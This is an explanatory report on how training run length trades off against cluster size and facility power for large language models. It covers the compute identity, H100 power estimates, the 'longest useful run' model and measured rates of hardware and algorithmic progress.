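# Training an AI model on fewer chips for longer: how far run length can replace facility size

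## How a compute budget, a number of chips and a run length fit together

An AI language model starts out as billions of more or less random numbers, called parameters. To train it, computers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts the next fragment of a word (a token), adjust the parameters so that it would have done slightly better, and repeat. Each step is simple, nearly all multiplication and addition, but there are so many steps that developers spread the arithmetic over thousands of specialized chips working in parallel for weeks or months.

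The model and the data determine how much arithmetic a run needs, but the developer chooses how quickly to do it. The same run can finish fast in a very large building or slowly in a small one. This choice matters more as large buildings become harder to supply with electricity. According to *AI energy use*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI, the power required to train the most advanced models was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of the hardware improved by only about 40% a year.

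### The terms and the identity

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a run's compute budget is the total number of FLOP it uses. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives two ways to work out this total. One is to count the operations. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

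For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure.

That number doesn't involve time, but the other method does, because it starts from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. A chip here means an AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia H100 GPU or a Google TPU. Its peak speed is the number of FLOP per second it could do if nothing slowed it down. For the H100, Nvidia gives 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. Meta's figures for Llama use the 16-bit format, so the example uses 989 trillion.

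A cluster is a set of networked chips that can work on one training run. The chips need a network because large runs are normally synchronous, meaning every chip must finish each step before any can begin the next. A data center is therefore not necessarily one cluster. Epoch AI, for example, counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as a single data center, whether or not a network joins them.

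No real run reaches peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for software (*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, 2026). Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic while training is running. Large distributed runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database of AI models, and Llama 3.1 405B had an MFU of 38–43%.

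A utilization percentage depends on which maximum it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, records 558 trillion FLOP per second on each H100. That is 56% of the chip's peak, which is MFU in the strict sense, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that one engineering handbook treats as the chip's highest achievable rate.

Failures also take time from a training run. When chips fail, the run stops, engineers restart it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), and the cluster repeats any work done since that save. Effective training time is the share of calendar time in which the run makes lasting progress. For Llama 3 it was above 90%, despite at least one interruption a day.

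Put together, these give an identity:

**compute budget = chips × peak speed × MFU × effective training time × run length**

Sevilla and colleagues use a version with a single utilization rate. Splitting that rate in two is useful here because slow arithmetic and lost hours have different causes and may change differently with cluster size.

### The example in chips and days

At 40% of peak, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful FLOP per second. Dividing 3.8×10^25 FLOP by that rate gives 9.6×10^10 chip-seconds, or 26.7 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Without interruptions, 16,384 chips, the largest number Meta used, would take 68 days. A quarter as many would take about 270 days, and an eighth as many about 540.

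Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, about 16% more than the estimate of 26.7 million. Most of the gap is probably lost time, since an effective training time of 90% would raise the estimate to 29.6 million. An MFU slightly above 38%, which is within the range Meta measured, would cover the rest. Some of the reported hours may also have gone into the tuning that follows the main run. The identity works well enough for planning, but its figure of 68 days assumes a cluster that never breaks down. At Meta's reported chip-hours, the same cluster needs 78 days.

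The same calculation works at other scales. The run in *Deep Ignorance* took 15,632 chip-hours, which is about five days on 128 H100s. On a single server with eight chips it would take 81 days, if the model fit and the MFU stayed the same. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any site known to Epoch AI, with the speed of 1.112 million H100s. If a single run could use the whole site at 40% of peak, Llama's 26.7 million chip-hours would take one day.

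There is also a minimum number of chips, because the model must fit in the cluster's memory. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of scripts for training this model, requires at least 576 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The full run would take more than five years on 576 chips.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but running it also takes power for the server's processors, memory and fans, for switches and storage, and for cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for a second database, on GPU clusters, account for this extra power with two multipliers. The first, 1.82, covers the rest of the server and comes from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-chip machine, which has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The second is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Specialized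 AI sites averaged 1.14 in 2023. Multiplying 700 watts by both gives about 1.45 kilowatts per H100.

That figure is for average conditions, and a builder planning for the peak load on a hot afternoon would allow for more power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its current database of data centers, adds 14% for equipment outside the servers. It also replaces the average PUE with a peak PUE, which is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. This gives 1.74 to 2.03 kilowatts per H100.

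Measured consumption is lower than the rating. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that an eight-chip H100 server drew at most 8.4 kilowatts in training, even with the chips close to fully busy. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) extended the work to runs on many servers in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*. In the most relevant case, 64 servers training a 175-billion-parameter language model averaged 7.67 kilowatts each, which is roughly 1.1 kilowatts per chip after applying a PUE of 1.14.

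The table uses 1.45 kilowatts for its main power figure. The range beside it runs from the measured average to the highest planning figure.

| H100s | Days, with no interruptions | Days, at Meta's reported chip-hours | Facility power | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 68 | 78 | 24 MW | 18–33 MW |
| 4,096 | 271 | 314 | 5.9 MW | 4.5–8.3 MW |
| 2,048 | 543 | 627 | 3.0 MW | 2.2–4.2 MW |

The uncertainty is close to a factor of two, which is a lot for anyone applying for a grid connection. But it hardly affects the comparison between rows, because the same error applies to each. However much power an H100 needs, the site for a run of a year and a half is about an eighth the size of the site for a ten-week run.

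All these figures are for H100s, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 2's computing equipment needs 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. An actual H100 needs 1.45 kilowatts, counted the same way.

### Power falls, energy does not

Using fewer chips for longer reduces the power a run draws but not the total energy it uses. In every row of the table, the example run's 26.7 million chip-hours at 1.45 kilowatts per chip use about 39 gigawatt-hours. A slower run needs a smaller grid connection, fewer transformers and less cooling equipment, but its electricity bill is about the same.

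Construction cost also scales roughly with the number of chips. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a site for 16,384 H100s costs about $900 million to build and a site for 2,048 costs about $110 million. Training the same model takes eight times as long at the smaller site.

Training a model on fewer chips can use slightly less energy. Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, trained the same models on different numbers of GPUs and found that energy use rose roughly in line with GPU-hours. One GPU used 17.6 kilowatt-hours to train an image classifier, while 256 GPUs used 20.3 in total because coordination wasted some of their time.

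The exception was a run on a single GPU, which left the rest of its four-GPU server switched on. The server's ordinary processors used 18.9 kilowatt-hours over that long run, compared with 6.7 when all four GPUs shared the work. Equipment that draws power regardless of the number of chips uses more energy the longer a run lasts, so total energy stays level only if the whole site shrinks along with the chip count. The experiment used small models on at most 256 GPUs, so the 15% difference may not carry over to a cluster of 16,000, though the rough proportionality is more likely to.

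### The savings shrink

The number of chips needed equals the compute budget divided by the product of run length and the other terms in the identity. Most of the reduction in chips therefore comes from the first months added to the run.

For the Llama example, again without interruptions, a three-month run takes about 12,200 H100s and 17.7 megawatts. Extending the run to six months halves both, saving 8.8 megawatts. A twelve-month run takes about 3,050 chips and 4.4 megawatts. Extending it by three months reduces both by only a fifth, saving 0.9 megawatts, about a tenth as much as the first three-month extension.

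Extending the training run of a larger model by the same proportion saves the same percentage of power but more megawatts. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or thirteen times Llama's budget. On H100s at the same 40% utilization, it would need around 160,000 chips and 230 megawatts to finish in three months, or 40,000 chips and 58 megawatts to finish in a year. Going from twelve months to fifteen would still save a fifth of that power, which can be worth the wait because it is about 12 megawatts, half of what Llama's 16,384 chips draw.

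### Two questions about run length

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend and must release a model on a fixed date. Starting at once allows the longest run but commits the money to today's chips. Starting later shortens the run, but the developer can then buy faster hardware with the same money and use better training methods that get more out of every FLOP. Beyond a certain run length, starting earlier produces a worse model than starting later. Epoch AI estimates this length, the longest useful run, from trends in hardware, algorithms and training budgets.

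Now suppose the developer has no deadline and wants to train a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B at the smallest possible site. Under the identity, the site needed for a run that starts on a given day keeps shrinking as the run gets longer, so eighteen months needs a smaller site than twelve, and twenty-four months a smaller one still. Someone who started later might have had a better model by the same date, but that doesn't change the size of the site this run needs.

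The longest useful run answers the first question, and it is a limit only for a developer who wants the most compute by a deadline. Someone who has three megawatts and cannot get more may sensibly train for longer. People easily mistake this limit for an answer to the second question and assume it applies to anyone training a model.

Four things limit how far a developer can extend a run. Chips improve, so developers who buy later get higher peak speeds. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a later and smaller run can overtake a slow one. Hardware failures reduce effective training time, and a longer run is exposed to them for more months, though it has fewer chips that can fail. The identity also leaves out the disadvantage of finishing late. For a developer that sells access to its models, this may be the first limit to matter, because competitors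 may already offer something better by the time the run ends.

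## Theory: when a later start beats a longer run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a short calculation for choosing between starting now and waiting for better hardware. Epoch AI still uses it to estimate the longest useful run.

### The basic model

The calculation starts from price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Sevilla and colleagues assume that it grows at a steady rate g, so chips bought at time S have a price-performance of

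**H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)**

Here H₀ is today's price-performance, S is in years from now, and e is the constant 2.718. For hardware, g is set at 0.281, based on an earlier estimate that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 32% a year.

The developer spends the whole budget at time S, trains until the deadline T and buys nothing more. Each dollar then yields its computing speed multiplied by the time left:

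**compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

A later start makes the middle term larger and the last term smaller. With five years to go, a month's delay buys chips that are 2.3% better and gives up 1.7% of the remaining time, so waiting pays. With two years to go, the chips still improve by 2.3% but the month is now 4.2% of the remaining time, so the developer should already have started. In general, a short delay improves the chips in proportion to g and costs time in proportion to 1/(T − S). The two balance when g = 1/(T − S), which means that the best run length is

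**L = T − S = 1/g**

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of compute per dollar with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g.

With g at 0.281, the best run lasts 3.6 years. The budget, the deadline and today's price-performance affect how much compute the developer ends up with, but not how long the run should be.

Missing the best run length by a year or so reduces compute only slightly. A developer with five years before its deadline who starts immediately gets 6% less compute than one who waits the ideal 17 months.

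### Better software and bigger budgets

A developer who waits can also use better training methods. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of improvement from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is a growth rate of 0.541, or about 72% a year. The gains from better chips and better methods multiply, so their growth rates add. The total is 0.822, and 1/0.822 gives a run of 1.2 years.

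Budgets were growing faster than hardware or software was improving. In 2022 the compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months. Better hardware explained only a small part of that growth, so Sevilla and colleagues attributed the rest, a continuous growth rate of 1.03 per year, to spending. A developer whose budget grows at this rate has 2.8 times as much money after waiting a year, which is a strong reason to delay buying chips. Hardware and budget growth together shorten the best run length to 9.1 months, and adding software progress shortens it to 6.5 months.

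| What improves over time | Chips added during the run? | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

The table shows the corrected results. Sevilla and colleagues fixed errors in 2022 and 2023 and added the last row in May 2026, but some of their text still has older figures, such as a lower limit of 2.5 months where the table has 6.5. Their headline figure of 14 to 15 months is the 1.2-year case, which assumes no growth in budgets.

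The spread from 6.5 months to 3.6 years comes entirely from what the developer gains by waiting. The 6.5-month figure doesn't apply to someone with a fixed grant, for example, because their budget won't grow while they wait.

### Adding chips during the run

The 6.5-month figure assumes that the developer buys every chip on the first day. Money that arrives later can't help the run, so it makes sense to delay the start until more is available. But a developer can save a checkpoint and resume on a larger cluster. Sevilla and colleagues model a developer who starts at time S with the money available then, and spends each new dollar on the best chips available the day it arrives.

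This removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget. If a run ends in December, a dollar that arrives in June buys chips on sale in June, which then run for six months whether training began in January or in May. A developer who delays the start from January to May has more money on the first day, but only because four months of income went unspent when it could have bought chips.

In the algebra, a short delay increases the first day's purchase in proportion to the growth rate of the budget and reduces later purchases by the same amount, so these effects cancel. The only remaining effect of waiting is that the money already in hand would buy better chips. The answer is therefore again 1 divided by the hardware rate, or 3.6 years.

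Better software brings some of the incentive back. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer settles the training recipe on the first day, so even a chip added in the last month runs the old methods. If g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware, software and budgets, and G is g_H + g_I, the best length L solves

**(1 + g_S/G) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1**

This has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives a run length of 10.2 months. That is shorter than the 1.2 years that hardware and software progress give with a flat budget, because much of the computing now happens late in the run. By the same formula, about 40% of the compute comes from chips added after the start. Delaying the start gives up some time on the small initial cluster, but all the chips added later then run a better training recipe.

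Adding chips to a live run is technically feasible, and the delay is trivial if the run lasts months. Most production systems still stop the run and restart it on the new set of machines, which takes minutes according to *LiveR* (2026), a paper on resizing training jobs. In a small test described in *DynaTrain* (2026), training paused for only 1.9 seconds because the new machines did most of their preparation while the old ones kept training.

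Housing the added chips is harder. In the 10.2-month case, the developer's total spending on hardware grows 2.4-fold from the first day to the last. The building and its grid connection must have enough capacity for the added chips from the outset, or expand as the cluster grows. Adding chips during the run provides more compute by the deadline, but it doesn't reduce the size of the site needed.

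### The smallest site for a fixed date

A developer who is short of electricity instead needs the smallest site that can reach a given capability by a given date. Sevilla and colleagues don't treat this case, but their assumptions are enough to solve it. The derivation below is this report's own.

Suppose the run lasts L years and must end on a given day. To make it longer, the developer has to start earlier, with older chips and an older recipe. The older chips are slower, and the older recipe needs more FLOP to reach the same capability. Together these multiply the number of chips by e^(gL), where g is the sum of the hardware and software rates. The extra time divides the number by L. So

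**chips needed = a constant × e^(gL) / L**

This is the reciprocal of the formula for compute per dollar, so it is smallest where that formula is largest, at L = 1/g. A run x times this best length needs e^(x−1)/x times the minimum number of chips. That is 89% more than the minimum at a quarter of the best length, 21% more at half and 36% more at double.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 1/g, based on newer growth rates for hardware and software, is 8.6 months. The table uses that figure to compare runs that all end on the same day.

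| Run length | Chips, by plain division | Chips, allowing for the earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| 8.6 months | 35% | 67% |
| 12 months | 25% | 71% |
| 18 months | 17% | 95% |
| 24 months | 13% | 144% |

Stretching the run from three months to 8.6 months, the length that needs the fewest chips, cuts the number needed by a third. The cut would be almost two thirds if the chip count fell in proportion to run length. If the three-month run takes 12,200 chips, as in the Llama example, the 8.6-month run takes about 8,200 rather than 4,300. A six-month run gets most of the saving, needing only 6% more chips than the minimum, but an eighteen-month run needs almost as many chips as a three-month run. A two-year run needs a larger site than a three-month run that finishes on the same day, because it has to start 21 months earlier.

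The hardware part of g should be the rate of improvement in speed per unit of whatever is scarce. This is speed per dollar when the budget is limited, as in the original model, speed per chip when the number of chips is limited, and speed per watt when power is limited. These rates needn't be equal, so the run length that minimizes a site's megawatts may differ slightly from the one that minimizes its cost.

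For runs that start on the same day, the size of site needed is still the total computation divided by the length of the run, so a developer who can accept any finishing date can make the site much smaller than the table suggests. However, a developer with such a site might finish sooner by starting later.

### With no deadline: the wait calculation

Suppose the size of the site is fixed but the finishing date is not, and training the model there would take three years with today's chips and methods. The developer can start now, or wait and fit the site with newer chips.

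Each day of waiting costs a day, but it also shortens the run ahead. The shortening is g multiplied by the length of that run, so waiting pays as long as the run would take more than 1/g. If W is the time the job would take today, the quickest plan is to

**wait (1/g) × ln(gW), then train for 1/g**

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1/g at 8.6 months, the developer of the three-year run should wait about a year and then train for 8.6 months. The model is ready after 1.74 years, well before the run that started at once.

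In the Llama example, training takes 543 days on 2,048 H100s. A developer who waited about 190 days and then installed the same number of newer chips would finish on about day 450. The gain is larger for smaller sites. With 576 chips, the total time falls from five years to 2.1 years, including a wait of more than 1.4 years.

Dividing the same work among half as many chips doubles the length of the run, but for a developer who waits to start, it delays the finishing date by only (1/g) × ln 2, which is six months at these rates. Each further halving adds another six months, until the model no longer fits in the cluster's memory. If one site could train the model in 8.6 months, a site one eighth the size would have it ready in a little over two years with a delayed start, compared with almost six years without one. These figures assume that progress continues at the same pace for the whole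 wait.

This calculation predates large AI models. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues applied it to scientific computing in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months, which makes 1/g equal to 26 months. Any job that would take less than 26 months should therefore start immediately. For a job that would take 41.2 months, they advised waiting a year and then computing for 26 months, which finishes 3.25 months earlier than starting at once.

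Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, reached the same result by imagining a race between two research groups, one that starts now and one that waits for a faster machine. The group that starts first wins only if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years (26 months). Frenkel advised against buying a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

The term "wait calculation" is used in work on spaceflight. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considered travellers who might set out for another star only for a faster ship to overtake them. For a given rate of growth, one departure date gives the earliest arrival, and travellers who leave before it risk being overtaken.

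In these papers, hardware was the only source of improvement for computers in 1999. Training has a second, faster source, which is why the threshold has fallen from 26 months to less than nine.

### How far the assumptions hold

New chips come in generations every one to two years rather than continuously, according to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 critique that also tested the model against past runs. Most runs are too short to span a release, so a developer who delays the start by a few weeks usually buys the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect the gaps between generations to change the best run length by only a few months.

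If no new chip is due before the deadline, only better software can justify starting later, and at the 2022 rates the best run length grows from 1.2 years to 1.8 years. If a chip with twice the price-performance is coming, then ignoring software, waiting for it is better whenever it arrives in the first half of the time remaining. For example, a developer with a year left should wait for a chip due in four months, but not for one due in seven.

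Nobody knows the future rate of progress either. Sevilla and colleagues borrow from portfolio theory the idea that uncertainty is a reason to avoid tying up capital in long projects, which favors shorter runs. Kennedy argues the opposite about spaceflight, where leaving early can turn out better than waiting if growth may change. The first argument seems stronger for training, since a developer who is still waiting can start next month if progress stalls, while one who has bought the chips can't exchange them. But a developer who waits a year for improvements that never come has lost the year.

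The rate of progress, g, could also rise. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems do all AI research. Developers could then use some of the efficiency gains to train faster, since a method that halves the compute needed for a model also halves the training time on the same number of chips. In the paper's central case, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles, and a sixth doubling goes to halving the training time. The rule L = 1/g also implies shorter runs, since doubling g halves the best run length. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software efficiency doubles every month. Counting only those software gains, the longest useful run would be about six weeks.

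The recipe matters a lot because software accounts for most of g once budgets are left out. In the model, the recipe is fixed on the first day. If developers could instead apply every improvement as soon as it appeared, with no loss, the 1.2-year run would lengthen to about 2.0 years by this reference's calculation. Real runs fall between these two cases, because developers can change some things partway through, such as the data or the learning rate, but a new architecture usually means starting again.

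A model whose training methods change midway also keeps some effects of the old methods. OpenAI repeatedly changed the design of its system for the video game Dota 2 during training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the old one. But OpenAI knew the final design only because it had done the long run first.

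Sevilla and colleagues also assume that the chips are worth nothing once the run ends. They charge the whole purchase price to a single run, which makes a short run look wasteful because the developer pays for chips that could work for years and uses them for a few months. In practice, the developer then uses the chips to train another model or serve customers, or rents them out. The 2023 critique lists this as one of the two most serious problems with Sevilla and colleagues' model.

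Suppose the developer can sell the chips after the run, and their value falls by a steady percentage each year. By a rough calculation, at the 2022 rates of hardware and software progress, stretching the run would improve compute per dollar only if the chips lost more than about 80% of their value each year. If they lost value more slowly, the best plan would be to buy late, train briefly and sell.

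That objection applies to the cost of a run but not to its power demand. Chips that will be useful next year still need power and cooling this year, so their resale value doesn't affect the formula for the smallest site. In this respect, the facility version of the model is more robust than the original.

Both versions assume perfect parallelism, meaning that twice as many chips finish in half the time. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) simulated spreading the same training steps over more H100s. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight times as many chips shortened the run only 2.7-fold, so chip-hours tripled. For one with 70 billion, an eightfold increase shortened the run 3.75-fold, and adding more chips did not shorten it further. Min calls these projections illustrative, and they describe an extreme way of speeding up a run. But where such losses occur, short runs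 need even larger sites than the formula predicts, and lengthening a run shrinks the required site by more.

Some runs can't be shortened, because training steps have to happen one after another. Min describes a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 10 trillion tokens about 214 times. Training would take 340 million steps of roughly two seconds each, or 22.6 years, and use only 6,144 H100s. More chips could process more data per step, but doing so with repeated data can make the model worse.

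Min found this in real training runs too, though with small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens did better on 64 GPUs when the deadline was short. When the deadline was four times as long, 16 GPUs gave the better model because smaller batches reduced overfitting. A developer running out of fresh text may therefore have a reason, unrelated to power, to use fewer chips.

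The deadline is also an assumption, and many developers don't have one. Sevilla and colleagues answer that competition has much the same effect, because many labs start runs at different times, and in any quarter the model with the most compute will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. This is a good argument about who leads, but it doesn't apply to a developer who is content to reach last year's frontier on a small site.

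### Why renting reverses the advice

A developer who buys chips pays the same for them whether they train for a month or a year, so a longer run provides more computation per dollar. A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, so a thousand chips for ten days cost the same as a hundred chips for a hundred days, and the longer run provides no more per dollar.

A renter still gains by waiting, because the rent for a given amount of computing falls as chips improve. At the 2022 rate of hardware improvement, a renter who waits a year gets 32% more compute for the same money. The best plan is then to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number of chips for a very short time. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't apply to a renter who needs only a small part of the available capacity.

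The limits of parallelism and of the rental market both constrain that plan for large models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers short-term reservations of up to 512 GPUs for up to six months. With H100s, the largest reservation would supply about 8% of the chip-hours in the Llama example. Bigger customers sign long contracts. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the average contract length grew from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A customer with a five-year contract must keep paying for the chips after the run ends, much as an owner does.

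Renting also doesn't shrink the facility, because someone still has to house the chips. A run compressed into the last few weeks before a deadline needs a larger facility than a longer run would.

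## Measured rates of progress and the limit they imply

Emberson and Edelman published the 8.6-month estimate of the longest useful run at Epoch AI in 2025. They put the growth of price-performance at 1.35x a year and algorithmic progress at 3x, meaning that each year a developer needs only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. The best run length is 1 divided by the total growth rate, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two factors:

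**1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.300 + 1.099) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

They left budget growth out because a developer can add new chips to a run that is already under way.

Algorithms account for almost four fifths of total progress, so most of the uncertainty comes from them. Emberson and Edelman's 90% range is 1.25x to 1.47x for hardware and 2x to 6x for algorithms. The table keeps hardware progress at 1.35x and varies only algorithmic progress.

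| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| 2x | 12.1 months |
| 3x | 8.6 months |
| 4x | 7.1 months |
| 6x | 5.7 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the algorithmic factor from 3 to 6 shortens the run by only a third. Allowing for uncertainty in both inputs, Emberson and Edelman get a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The upper end is a little longer than the 13.1 months the formula gives with both inputs at their lowest, probably because the 2x is rounded.

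### Speed per dollar, per chip and per watt

The hardware rate in the formula has to measure improvement per unit of whatever is scarce, such as money or power. If the price of chips halves and nothing else about them changes, a developer with a fixed budget can buy twice as many, but a developer whose grid connection is already full gains nothing from having waited, because it has no power to run the extra chips.

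Speed per dollar has grown faster than Emberson and Edelman assumed. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. This ratio grew by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, and with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the longest useful run is 8.0 months.

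Price-performance grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The formula gives a maximum run length of 10.4 months at the slow pace and 6.7 months at the fast one. Each phase lasted about a year and a half, longer than either run, so a developer who knows that a new generation is close has more reason to wait than the average rate suggests.

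Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip grew at a trend rate of 35% a year. Comparing two of Nvidia's leading chips gives a much higher rate, 80% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 of 2025 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, but it also costs 5.5 times as much. Part of the progress per chip comes from making each chip bigger and more expensive, so speed has improved faster per chip than per dollar.

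Speed per watt grows more slowly. Rahman found that leading chips alone improve by 40% a year (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 34% a year, nearly all of it from more efficient chips. Colossus 2 fits this pattern. Its power saving over actual H100s amounts to an improvement of roughly 30% a year over the two years or so between the chip generations.

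| What is scarce | Hardware growth per year | Longest useful run, with 3x algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1.49x | 8.0 months |
| Chips, by the general trend | 1.35x | 8.6 months |
| Chips, from the P100 to the GB300 | 1.80x | 7.1 months |
| Power, by the chips alone | 1.40x | 8.4 months |
| Power, by whole supercomputers | 1.34x | 8.6 months |

The limit for a site short of power is therefore almost exactly the one Emberson and Edelman calculated for a developer short of money. The choice of hardware measure would matter more if algorithms improved more slowly. At 1.3x a year instead of 3x, the limits in the same five rows would range from 14 to 22 months.

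### Where the factor of three comes from

The usual figure for algorithmic progress goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and the score on standard collections of text. The score, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Ho and colleagues started from a known relation between the loss, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

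**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit the other constants to the results. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a steady percentage each year. If a model from 2020 predicts text better than one from 2016 with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to better methods. Since compute is proportional to N times D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

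On this basis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to the compute falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The range has since widened. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports a recalculated range of 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data. In the run-length formula, those figures give limits from 17 months down to less than three months. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the method treats every lab as having equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

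Other researchers pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of compute that has reached it. This method needs fewer assumptions, but few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

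*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line through several such models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16x to 60x a year. Ho's own best guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. The longest useful run would be 4.6 months at 10x and 2.7 months at 60x.

These higher figures include progress in post-training, the tuning that follows the main run, so they are too high for the formula. A developer who starts the main run early can still use the newest post-training methods when it ends. Only improvements the developer has to commit to on the first day are a reason to start later.

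### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the trend. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

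Gundlach and colleagues then compared two architectures at several sizes: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. They extrapolate that at 2023 compute budgets, switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text added another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

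Their total is 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year, which would make the longest useful run 11.5 months. They extrapolated a long way to get it, since the 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times those of their LSTM experiments. But Ho and colleagues' own data are compatible with gains that depend on scale. An equation that allowed for this, by letting the exponents α and β change over time, fit about as well as the version Ho and colleagues chose.

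A developer with a small site who already trains transformers has made the big switch from LSTMs. That switch would bring a larger benefit if the next run were ten times larger, but waiting a year and training on the same budget adds nothing to it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the architecture. Progress across the series is 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but zero when measured against ordinary transformers, because the variant is always twice as efficient.

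A yearly rate of progress means little without a baseline and a compute budget. To choose a run length, a developer should measure progress against the recipe it would use today, at the size of run it can afford. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget, Gundlach and colleagues find only about a 20-fold gain since 2012, or roughly 31% a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, reaches nearly the same rate by a different method. It puts the combined gain from all post-transformer improvements in architecture and training method at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The longest useful run would then be 21 months. This is a quick estimate by a writer who disclaims expertise in the subject. Gundlach's later work, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a rate of 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed, which gives a limit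 of just under 16 months.

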